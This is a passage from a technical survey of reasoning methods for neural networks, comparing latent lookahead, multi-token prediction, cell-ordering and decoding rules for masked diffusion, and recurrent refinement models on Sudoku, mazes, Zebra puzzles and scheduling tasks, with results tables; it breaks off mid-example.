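All the methods so far leave the model to choose each token in a single forward pass. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, give it extra computation before it commits. Normally, a model turns its final hidden state, a list of numbers, into a token and reads that token back in. In latent lookahead, it reads the hidden state itself back in and repeats this for τ steps. Training compares the resulting τ states with the next τ correct tokens:

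L = (next-token loss) − Σⱼ log p(xₙ₊ⱼ | x₁, …, xₙ, z₁, …, z_τ)

The z's are the hidden states that the model has fed back, and j runs from 1 to τ. There is no causal mask between these states, so information about a later token can change the prediction for an earlier one. For example, if the first blank in a Sudoku row could be 1 or 3, but a later blank in that row can only be 3, the later state can rule out 3 for the first blank, leaving 1. The model then generates its next token from the first of the τ states.

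Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on four tasks. In ProsQA, the model must decide which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a starting node. One comparison model received the same number of pause tokens, which only add computation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
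| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes, 7×7 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The Sudoku and ProsQA gains are substantial, but the maze result is weak. The test set had about 200 mazes, so a gain of three percentage points means the model solved about six more.

On 4×4 Sudoku, a two-layer model with 15 lookahead steps scored 89%, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which uses about as much computation, scored 80.0%, so extra depth doesn't explain the result. Feeding the states back without training the intermediate ones on future tokens also helped, but less. Multi-token heads improved accuracy at first and then stopped helping as they predicted further ahead, whereas latent lookahead kept improving.

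Latent lookahead changes the training objective, but it also adds computation during generation and removes part of the causal mask, so its results don't isolate the effect of the objective. When Noci and colleagues restored the mask between the hidden states, accuracy fell, so the ability to revise early predictions accounts for some of the gain.

### Do the gains carry over to large language models?

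Multi-token prediction is already common in large models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those that use it. But developers value it largely for speed, so its popularity is not evidence that it improves planning. They keep the extra heads to draft several tokens at once, which the model then checks in a single pass.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, 7-billion-parameter models did no better on standard multiple-choice tests when trained to predict two tokens, and slightly worse when trained to predict four. They improved a little at summarising. Mahajan and colleagues made a broader comparison by training 8-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens. Each alternative method used one extra head. Unlike the standard version, DeepSeek's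 gives that head additional input. The mathematics and programming scores count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | DeepSeek's version | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (general reasoning) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (general reasoning) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
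| MATH (mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

Standard multi-token prediction improved programming scores but lowered both mathematics scores. The learned summary did best overall, but next-token training scored higher on GSM8K, and the difference on MATH is within the margin of error. The summary method needs a second model of the same size to read backwards, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Mahajan and colleagues did not test whether next-token training would have matched it if given twice the computation. In models with 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version led on four of the six tests, and the learned summary led only on GSM8K.

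Predicting further ahead helped more consistently when data was scarce. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the 8-billion-parameter experiment, training the models 20 times on the same 50 billion tokens. All the methods that predicted further ahead beat next-token training on average. This resembles the binary-tree result, where multi-token training had its clearest lead with little data.

Part of the disappointing record may come from how developers train the extra heads. Teoh splits a head's error signal into two parts:

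p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

Here p is the extra head's prediction, x is the actual token, and q is the model's own prediction for that token after reading everything before it. The first part moves p towards q, which is better informed. The second part is mostly noise, because x comes from only one of many possible continuations. Teoh found that this noise interferes more as models grow. Removing it from the signal that reaches the shared network improved accuracy over standard multi-token training at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

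Adding lookahead to a finished model has had less effect than training with it from the start. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, fine-tuned extra heads onto existing models and mostly saw small average gains, such as 0.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B. These models also generated several tokens at a time, and mistakes in one block carried over into the next. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 (1B) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) to use latent lookahead. OLMo's score on GSM8K rose from 38.0% to 39.0% with four lookahead steps but fell to 37.9% with six, and Qwen did no better at Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining may already have taught these models some lookahead, but did not test this.

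## Sudoku and Zebra puzzles: choosing which cell to fill next

Writing the route backwards made every path-star graph easy, but no single order works for every Sudoku, because the easiest order for filling in the cells differs from puzzle to puzzle. A standard Sudoku is a partly filled 9×9 grid that the player completes so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The smaller version below uses the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes.

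| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Row 2 | ? | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Row 3 | 2 | ? | ? | 3 |
| Row 4 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Filling row by row starts with the top-left cell. Its column contains a 2 and its box a 4, so it could be 1 or 3. The cell below it is easier because its row contains 4 and 1 and its column contains 2, so it must be 3. That leaves only 1 for the top-left cell. A model that writes row by row has to make both deductions before it writes its first digit, and in a full-size puzzle the chain of deductions can be far longer.

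Swapping the top two rows gives another valid puzzle in which the top-left cell is the easy one. No fixed order suits both versions, so a good solver has to look for an easy cell at each step.

### Teaching a left-to-right model the solving order

A left-to-right model can fill cells in any order if each entry includes its position. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) wrote each cell as three tokens for its row, column and digit, so the entry for row 2, column 1 can come before anything in row 1. They trained transformers with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million puzzles, using ordinary next-token prediction, and varied the order of the entries in the training solutions.

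The solving order came from a program that uses seven strategies common among human players. It tries the simple strategies first and harder ones only when those fail. Shah and colleagues removed every puzzle that the program could not finish, so the remaining puzzles can be solved without guessing or backtracking.

| Order of cells in the training solutions | Cells correct (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
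|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 |
| Row by row | 58.64 | 7.2 |
| Solving order | 94.23 | 87.18 |

The architecture, the loss and the length of the answers were the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes from the order of the data, not from extra written reasoning. Five of the seven strategies only rule out digits, and the training solutions omit those steps, so the model has to do the equivalent work internally. Shah and colleagues compared the model's highest-ranked digits for each empty cell with the digits the program had not yet ruled out, and the two sets overlapped by more than 93% on average.

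Solving a Sudoku this way involves finding an easy cell and then working out its digit. To see which step was harder, Shah and colleagues used the program to give the model the next cell during testing. With this help, the model trained on the solving order got 99.02% of the digits right, so most of its earlier mistakes had come from trying a hard cell when an easier one was available.

Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once and continues the most probable ones, reduced these mistakes. Keeping five raised the share of puzzles solved from 87.18% to 94.21%.

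### Why masked diffusion trains on hard problems

A left-to-right model given puzzle cells in solving order trains mostly on easy steps, but a masked diffusion model has to fill in whichever cells are randomly hidden. The exponential number of these fill-in problems makes training difficult, and Kim and colleagues argue that on some data many of them are also too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

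The argument uses artificial data with two kinds of token. Latent tokens are independent random choices, and observation tokens follow from them by simple rules. For example, the latents could be the colours of numbered counters, each picked at random from five colours, and each observation could record whether two particular counters differ. A model that reads the colours first has an easy task. It can only guess the colours, since they are random, but it can then work out each observation by comparing two of them.

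Now hide all the colours and most of the observations. The model has to work out which counters share a colour from scattered facts, such as that counters 3 and 8 differ. This is a version of graph colouring, a classic globally constrained problem, and its difficulty depends on how many facts are visible:

- If each counter differs from fewer than about 13.2 others on average, the facts contain too little information to tell a hidden colouring from random noise.
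- Above 16, an efficient method called belief propagation can recover much of the colouring. It repeatedly updates the probable colours of each counter from those of its neighbours.
- Between these values, the facts contain more information than any efficient algorithm is expected to extract.

The expectation in the last case is a conjecture from statistical physics, the 1RSB cavity prediction. Assuming it holds, Kim and colleagues prove that hiding tokens at random, at the right rate, produces one of these hard problems with a probability that does not fall to zero as the sequence grows. More training data would not help, because the result applies even to an algorithm that has all the rules. The hard problems occur when nearly all the tokens are hidden, as they are when generation begins.

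The proof concerns artificial data, so it doesn't show that Sudoku or ordinary text contains such problems. For text, the evidence is experimental. Kim and colleagues trained left-to-right models on documents whose tokens they had shuffled into a fixed order. The models predicted shuffled text worse than normal text, and the gap was smaller when the order was closer to the original.

### Two rules for choosing the next cell

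A model doesn't need to solve every fill-in problem it met in training if it can avoid the hard ones when it generates an answer. Kim and colleagues compare two rules that use the model's own probabilities to choose where to write. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely digits in a cell, the rules score it as follows:

- Top-probability score = p₁
- Margin score = p₁ − p₂

The model fills the cell with the highest score. The top-probability rule is the usual form of confidence-based decoding, and Kim and colleagues proposed the margin rule as an improvement. The two can disagree:

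| Cell | p₁ | p₂ | Top-probability score | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | **0.50** | 0.01 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | **0.35** |

The top-probability rule fills cell A, where two digits each have a probability close to 50%. The margin rule fills cell B, where one digit is much more likely than any other. Kim and colleagues argue that the margin measures certainty better in Sudoku, where two digits are often plausible for the same cell. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, its best guess for A has a 50% chance of being right and its best guess for B only 45%, so it isn't obvious that the margin rule should work better.

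### Sudoku and Zebra scores

Kim and colleagues trained diffusion models on the puzzles of Shah and colleagues, and also tested them on Zebra puzzles. In a Zebra puzzle, the player uses clues to match people in a row of houses with their favourite drinks, house colours and so on. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two houses, two people and two foods. The clues are that Robert lives in the first house and Tom likes pizza. The name for the first house is given, but the player must deduce its food. Since Tom likes pizza, Robert must like hamburgers.

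The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The left-to-right models have 42 million parameters, while the diffusion models have 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra. The hard Sudokus are about a million puzzles that Shah and colleagues had removed because their program could not solve them.

| Model | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, without the solving order | 9.73 | not given | 80.31 |
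| Left to right, trained on the solving order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, top-probability | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, margin | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |

The three diffusion rows use the same trained network, so the rise from 6.88% to 89.49% on Sudoku comes entirely from decoding. Order matters less for Zebra puzzles, where even the models without a good order solved more than three-quarters. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because their test set includes many small puzzles.

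The large Sudoku gap between the two rules comes from the random noise that Kim and colleagues' procedure added to the scores before choosing a cell, not from the cause they proposed. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with noise, 18.71% for top-probability and 91.53% for margin, but without noise top-probability did better than margin. The margin rule is therefore less sensitive to noise, but not better in general.

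One possible reason is that margin separates certain cells from uncertain ones more widely than top-probability does. A cell split evenly between two digits scores about 0.5 for top-probability but 0 for margin, while a certain cell scores 1 under both. Noise is therefore less likely to rank the uncertain cell above the certain one.

Diffusion with the margin rule solved 49.88% of the hard Sudokus, while the left-to-right model trained on the solving order solved 32.57%. These puzzles need backtracking or a strategy outside the program's seven. Kim and colleagues suggest that diffusion does better because it learns more about Sudoku from its many fill-in problems. The left-to-right model was also at a disadvantage because it learned its order from a program that can't solve any of these puzzles. Neither model can change a digit after filling it in, unlike the recurrent solvers that researchers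 test on Sudoku-Extreme, another hard collection.

These scores are also lower than the 100% that Ye and colleagues reported for diffusion on Sudoku. Their model also had 6 million parameters and used top-probability decoding, which reached only 18.51% here. Kim and colleagues conclude that the earlier puzzles were significantly easier. The noise accounts for much of the low score, so that comparison alone is weak evidence, but the left-to-right results support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues' left-to-right model solved 20.7% after training on 100,000 puzzles, about twice the 9.73% reached here with 1.8 million. Comparing 100% with 89.49% therefore doesn't reveal which diffusion method is better.

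### How much of the gap is due to order?

Without the solving order, the left-to-right model trails the best diffusion result on Sudoku by about 80 percentage points. Training it on that order closes the gap by 77 points. The model still has a causal mask, learns by next-token prediction and writes one token after another, so none of these can explain most of the failure. With beam search, it scores 94.21%, compared with 89.49% for diffusion, but the left-to-right model has seven times as many parameters.

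Both kinds of model need a way to fill the easy cells first. Being able to write anywhere is not enough for diffusion. When it filled cells in random order, it solved fewer Sudokus than the left-to-right model that had no solving order. Diffusion's practical advantage is that it can use its own probabilities to find the easy cells, whereas the left-to-right model needed a program to supply 1.8 million worked examples of a good order.

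A good order at test time is not always enough, though. Shah and colleagues also gave their program's hints, which always pointed to an easy cell, to the left-to-right model trained on random orders. Its share of correct cells rose by only about three points, to 54.57%. The researchers suspect that training on random cells, many of them very hard, had stopped the model from learning even simple deductions.

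The diffusion model also trains on randomly chosen cells, yet filling cells in a better order at test time raised its score enormously. Something in its training or architecture must have let it learn the easy deductions despite also training on the hard ones. It could use information from the whole grid at every position, and its loss and representation of the puzzle were different too. These experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

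### Learning the order

Simple rules need not give the best order, so several groups have trained a small additional network to choose the next cell. Mohamud and colleagues left the diffusion model unchanged and trained a network with about 50,000 parameters on the loss

L = −Σᵢ q(i) × log pᵢ

Here q(i) is the probability of choosing blank i next, and pᵢ is the probability that the diffusion model assigns to the correct token there. The loss is lowest when the small network always chooses the blank with the highest pᵢ. The correct answers are unavailable at test time, so the network has to predict which blank that is from the diffusion model's probabilities and internal state.

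| Order of filling | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 7.33 |
| Top-probability, with noise | 18.71 |
| Margin, with noise | 91.53 |
| Learned | 93.75 |
| Chosen using the correct answers | 100 |

The last row shows that the trained model could complete every test puzzle if it always filled the right cell next. That is an upper limit, since a procedure that checks the answers can also pick cells where the model is right by luck. Still, it suggests that the remaining errors come from decoding. Further ordinary training of the diffusion model left its scores almost unchanged, at 18.73% with top-probability and 91.52% with margin. Order made much less difference on 3-SAT, where random order scored 87.23% and the learned order 89.00%.

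Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the small network only when the finished answer was correct. The learned order improved Sudoku accuracy by 20.1% over random order and by 11.2% over top-probability. Such gains may not carry over to other tasks. In *Unmask the State*, Kong, Choi and Jo (2026) measured how much diffusion models could gain by changing their filling strategy at particular steps. The potential gain varied widely across ten tasks, none of them Sudoku.

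The best order for a person may not be the best for a model. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a billion-parameter diffusion model on a different collection of Sudokus. They trained a small network to choose orders that gave the correct solution a high probability over the whole sequence of steps, so an early choice could be rewarded for making later cells easier.

| Order of filling | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning on that order (%) |
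|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.7 | not given |
| Human solving order | 76.6 | 97.8 |
| Margin | 80.0 | not given |
| Top-probability | 82.0 | not given |
| Learned | 91.8 | 97.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the human order did worse than either simple rule. The diffusion model had learned from randomly hidden cells, so the logically simplest steps were not always the ones it predicted best. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict each cell in a fixed sequence, using either the human order or the learned one. With the human order, the model's score rose 21 points, matching its score with the learned order.

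This agrees with the left-to-right results, where the solving order worked once the model had trained on it. But the comparison doesn't include fine-tuning on a poor order, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself.

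## Hard Sudoku and mazes: networks that refine a whole answer repeatedly

A good filling order helps only while some cell is easy to fill. In the hardest Sudokus, a person reaches points where no cell is easy and has to try a digit, follow its consequences, and erase it if it leads to a contradiction. A model that can't change a filled cell has to do all of this internally before it writes. Alternatively, a network can fill in the whole grid at once, mistakes included, and then correct it repeatedly.

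*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of this kind and two difficult tests. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a fast conventional solver has to backtrack 22 times on average, compared with 0.45 times in a recent handmade collection. Maze-Hard contains 30×30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. On both tests, an answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right. Each test comes with only 1,000 training examples, although researchers turn each Sudoku into about 1,000 equivalent ones, for instance by swapping digits.

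### Two states and sixteen rounds

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) consists of two small transformers with 27 million parameters in total. Neither has a causal mask. Each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers for every cell of the grid. Latent lookahead also feeds internal states back into the network, but only for the next few tokens, whereas HRM does it for the entire answer. One round, or "segment", works as follows:

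1. The low-level network updates its state twice, using the puzzle and both states.
2. The high-level network updates its state once, using both states.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. An output layer turns the high-level state into digit probabilities for every cell at once.

The next segment starts from the last one's final states and can change any digit. After 16 segments, the puzzle has passed through the equivalent of 384 layers.

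Training scores the full answer after every segment, a method called deep supervision. For a Sudoku, the loss of segment m is

L = −(1/81) × Σᵢ log pₘ(xᵢ) + (stopping loss)

where pₘ(xᵢ) is the probability that segment m gives to the correct digit in cell i. Training adjusts the weights after each segment and treats the incoming states as fixed, so the error signal never travels back into earlier segments. Each segment therefore learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

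The stopping loss trains the model to estimate whether to stop or continue. This saves time in training, where HRM runs fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku before moving to another. In testing, the standard procedure is to run all 16 segments regardless of the estimate. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tried using the estimate to decide when to stop in testing too, and found that running every segment was still the most accurate.

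### A smaller network with a draft and notes

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single network f with two layers. It carries a draft answer y and a set of working notes z. With x as the puzzle, one cycle is:

- z ← f(x + y + z), six times
- y ← f(y + z), once

In each step, TRM runs three cycles, scores the draft, and carries y and z into the next step, for up to 16 steps. The error signal travels back through all seven updates of the last cycle, whereas in HRM it covers only the final update of each network. A separate output estimates the probability that the whole draft is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle once this estimate passes 50%. Testing uses all 16 steps, as in HRM.

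The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, with written reasoning | 671 billion for R1, others undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (19 million for mazes) | 87.4 | 0.0 |

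The first two rows are very different baselines. The large language models write from left to right and could reason in writing, but they weren't trained on these puzzle sets and date from the first half of 2025. The one-pass transformer was trained on the same examples as HRM and didn't reason in writing. It predicts every cell at once, so left-to-right writing can't explain its failure. It lacks repeated computation and the chance to revise. Too little data also contributed, since the model solved 16.9% of the Sudokus when trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

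These comparisons don't include a left-to-right model that was trained on the same puzzles and can reason in writing, which would be the most informative comparison. They are therefore good evidence that many passes work better than one, but weak evidence against left-to-right generation.

### Which part produces the gain

HRM's hierarchy contributes little to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two networks with one ordinary transformer of the same size inside the same loop, accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of the original. Allowing two segments in training instead of one added 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the score.

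Experiments on Sudoku support this. Ge and colleagues removed HRM's high-level network and doubled the depth of the low-level one, and the resulting model was at least as accurate and ran in less than half the time. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained several networks of 25 to 28 million parameters on the same Sudoku-Extreme data. Two transformers that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles, about as many as HRM. A one-pass transformer never solved more than 0.4%. Each score is the network's best result from several points in training, measured on the same 500 test puzzles. Choosing the best result inflates the scores slightly but can't explain a gap this large.

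Part of the loop's benefit comes during training. ARC Prize found that a model trained with up to 16 segments scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one, even when the first model used only one segment at test time. The same may be true of mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's route is mostly settled after the first segment, and that freezing either state from then on made little difference. Later revision therefore adds little, although the first segment already contains several updates.

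Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version of TRM | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for draft and notes | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5 |
| Attention between cells | 74.7 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| Error signal through the last two updates only | 56.5 |

The last change lowers TRM's score by 31 points, almost to HRM's level, so the way the error signal travels matters more than any of the architectural changes. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not know why reusing a tiny network works better than using a larger and deeper one, but suspects that the larger one overfits. With 1,000 original puzzles, a network with less capacity to memorise has an advantage, which might shrink with more data.

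### Refinement or guessing?

Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM's error on a single puzzle typically dropped quickly at first, stayed flat for many segments, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. In some failures, the state settled on a wrong answer and stopped changing. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, which looks like steady refinement. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing at complete solutions. "Guessing" is a strong word for a method that fills in dozens of cells correctly, but their results do show that extra segments are not a series of small corrections.

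HRM can fail even on a Sudoku with one empty cell. It had trained only on extreme puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged, and on very easy puzzles it kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding partly solved puzzles to the training data, which also raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. They then got more guesses per puzzle by running the model on altered versions of it and combining networks saved at different points in training. Together, the three changes raised accuracy to 96.9%.

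The wrong answers on which HRM settles have a natural description in terms of energy-based generation, which LeCun favours over left-to-right writing. An energy-based model learns a function E(x, y) that scores a whole answer y to a question x, with lower scores for better answers. To generate, it starts from a draft and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the score:

y ← y − η × (gradient of E with respect to y)

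Here η is the step size, and y holds probabilities for each cell, which allows small adjustments. A simple energy for Sudoku would count the clashes in rows, columns and boxes. The method can get stuck in a local minimum, such as a grid with two clashes where every small change creates more. Ren and Liu found that HRM's false resting points resemble local minima of such a count. HRM doesn't compute an energy, so this result illustrates the main hazard of the approach but is little evidence of how well a trained energy-based model would do.

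### Adding noise to escape a wrong answer

Adding random noise is a standard way to escape a local minimum. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) add noise to TRM's internal state at every step, run the same puzzle up to 100 times in parallel, and keep the draft with the highest correctness estimate from TRM itself. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.28% to 98.75% without retraining.

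Running TRM many times helped much more than running it for longer. On 49 pencil puzzles of five types, running it for 100 times as many steps raised its score from 62.6% to 69.4%, while 100 noisy runs of normal length reached 89.8%. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 92 of 100 runs got stuck in the same place and eight found the solution.

The gain on Maze-Hard was smaller, from 83.8% to 87.0%, and came from choosing the most common answer across runs. At least one run was right for 95.7% of the mazes, but selecting by the correctness estimate often missed it. The benchmark accepts only one shortest route even where several exist. Counting every shortest route as correct raises the 83.8% to 90.8% and the 87.0% to 93.2%.

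Sghaier and colleagues also compare their model with language models from late 2025 and early 2026 that could reason at length. On the 49 pencil puzzles, the best of these, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.7% in a single response, while the probabilistic TRM reached 91.2% with its best settings. But TRM had trained on nearly 100,000 puzzles of the same kinds, and nobody outside the companies knows how many the language models were trained on. A one-pass transformer trained on TRM's data solved only 2.0%, which again suggests that TRM's performance depends on its loop and not only on its training data.

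### Training a network on its own drafts

Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, start from a different method, flow matching, which turns random noise into an answer gradually. Training mixes the two:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × correct answer

The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the correct answer. To generate, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and moves towards its own predictions until t reaches 1. This solved only 13.1% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Feeding each prediction back in as an extra input lets the network revise it, which raised the score to 32.6%.

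The remaining problem was a mismatch similar to the one teacher forcing creates. In training, the network's draft came from a single pass over a mixture containing part of the correct answer, but in use it came from a long chain of the network's own predictions, including their errors. Running more steps made the network more confident in wrong answers. Helbling and colleagues therefore trained it on drafts from its own multi-step runs, a technique they call Fixed-Point Forcing. Accuracy rose to 99.2% on average and 99.5% in the best case, with 7 million parameters and 1,000 original training puzzles. The architecture and loss stayed the same, so a looped network also needs training on how to correct the errors it produces.

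Each maze in the paper's tests has only one route. The paper's best model solved 99.9% of the mazes, but masked diffusion with confidence-based decoding solved all of them. The same masked method solved only 19.1% of Sudoku-Extreme in the paper's tests. Apparently, a good order for filling in the cells can be enough for mazes, while the hardest Sudokus benefit much more from revision.

### Keeping several candidates per cell

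In masked diffusion, a cell is either blank or filled, so the model can't record that only 7 and 9 are still possible. Casado Noguerales, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Discrete Diffusion*, store a set of candidate digits for each cell, like a human player's pencil marks. Training corrupts these sets. For each of the nine digits, with probability t, a coin toss decides whether the digit is in the set. With t at 0.5, the correct digit is present 75% of the time, alongside two wrong ones on average. The network learns to predict the correct digit from the corrupted sets. During generation, the model removes unlikely candidates and can restore them if changes elsewhere make them plausible again.

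Casado Noguerales and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of diffusion, using the same 43-million-parameter architecture, 3.8 million training boards and one attempt per puzzle. They also varied how much the model could revise. In the third column below, the model proposes a full grid at each step and then corrupts it again, so every cell can change. For masked diffusion, this means remasking. The last column adds further tuning, such as focusing revision on uncertain cells.

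| What a cell can hold | Basic generation (%) | Fresh corruption at each step (%) | Best settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank or a digit (masked diffusion) | 70.3 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| A digit that may be wrong | 76.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Candidates that the model can only remove | 71.9 | 86.0 | 91.2 |
| Candidates that the model can remove and restore | 76.4 | 94.5 | 96.3 |

The second and third columns use the same trained networks, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence that revision helps. Reopening every cell added about 10 points for masked diffusion and 18 for the two methods that can change any cell in either direction. Candidate sets contributed less, beating single changeable digits by 0.8 points overall and by about 3 points on puzzles with 22 clues or fewer.

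### Specialists, not language models

Most of these networks learn one family of puzzles with a fixed grid size. Their designs can also be specialised. TRM without attention does better on Sudoku than the version with attention, but it solves no mazes. Sghaier and colleagues trained a single TRM on six types of pencil puzzle, but all of them had to fit a 10×10 grid.

On ARC-AGI, the networks receive an identification number for each puzzle instead of the examples that define it, and they learn during training which rule belongs to each number. ARC Prize points out that HRM therefore works only on puzzles whose numbers appeared in its training data. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the puzzle number given to TRM with a blank or random one reduced its accuracy to zero. Unlike a language model, these networks can't attempt a new puzzle from a written description.

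Binary Discrete Diffusion is the only one of these methods that researchers also tested on ordinary text. Casado Noguerales and colleagues trained it on three text collections and compared the output with human writing. Candidate sets did best on one collection, single changeable tokens on another, and masked diffusion on the third, each by a small margin.

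## Logic grids, nurse rosters and job-shop schedules: revising a partial answer

The recurrent puzzle solvers can correct a whole grid, but they can't read a puzzle described in words. A masked diffusion language model can, and it can also erase part of its answer by turning filled cells back into blanks. Deciding when to erase is difficult. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, base the decision on the model's confidence about the cells that are still blank. They call this "blackboard" inference because the model writes on and wipes a fixed grid. They tested it on logic puzzles, staff rosters and factory schedules.

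### Three kinds of grid

The logic puzzles are a harder version of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 Zebra puzzles that Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ZebraLogic*. One of their examples has three houses, and the solver must work out who lives in each (Eric, Peter or Arnold), what they drink and what their hobby is. The clues amount to this:

- Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water.
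- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- The milk drinker is not in house 2.
- Neither Arnold nor the photographer is in house 1.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so Eric can't be in house 1 and must be in house 3. Arnold then has to be in house 2, which leaves Peter for house 1. As in the seating problem, the first name to write depends on the whole chain of deductions.

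A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which is 216 here and more than 100 quadrillion for the largest puzzles in the benchmark. Lin and colleagues also measure difficulty by "conflicts", the number of times a standard solver called Z3 hits a contradiction and has to backtrack.

In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% of the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-405B solved 32.6% and none of the largest puzzles. Repeated attempts helped only a little. Taking a vote among 32 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 31.7% to 38.0%. Lin and colleagues found longer written reasoning more promising, since the o1 models wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o. All of these models write from left to right, so the original finding concerned how much reasoning a model could write out, not the order in which it wrote.

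Jeon and colleagues built ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 new puzzles generated to have more conflicts. The average number of conflicts roughly doubled, from 28.9 to 59.4, while the size of the search space rose only slightly on a logarithmic scale. The proportional increase was largest for small puzzles, from an average of 0.3 conflicts to 6.0. The original small puzzles had needed almost no backtracking.

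In the nurse rostering task, each row of the grid is a nurse, each column is a day, and each cell holds "day", "late", "night" or "off". A rule might be that a certain nurse has exactly one day off, or never works two day shifts in a row. Only one roster satisfies all the rules, and the model has to get every cell right.

Job-shop scheduling asks for the best answer and not just a valid one. Suppose a workshop has two machines and three jobs:

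- Job A needs machine 1 for 3 hours, then machine 2 for 2 hours.
- Job B needs machine 2 for 2 hours, then machine 1 for 1 hour.
- Job C needs machine 1 for 2 hours, then machine 2 for 3 hours.

If machine 1 starts with job A, the schedule takes at least 8 hours. If it starts with job C, the schedule can take 7 hours, the minimum possible because machine 2 alone has 7 hours of work. When the model writes the order of jobs on each machine, its first entry can rule out the best schedule.

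### Mean confidence

Mean confidence is the average, over the blank cells of a partly filled grid, of the highest probability that the model gives to any value in each:

C = (1/|M|) × Σᵢ maxᵥ p(xᵢ = v | the partly filled grid)

Here M is the set of blank cells and v runs over the values a cell could take. Suppose three cells are still blank.

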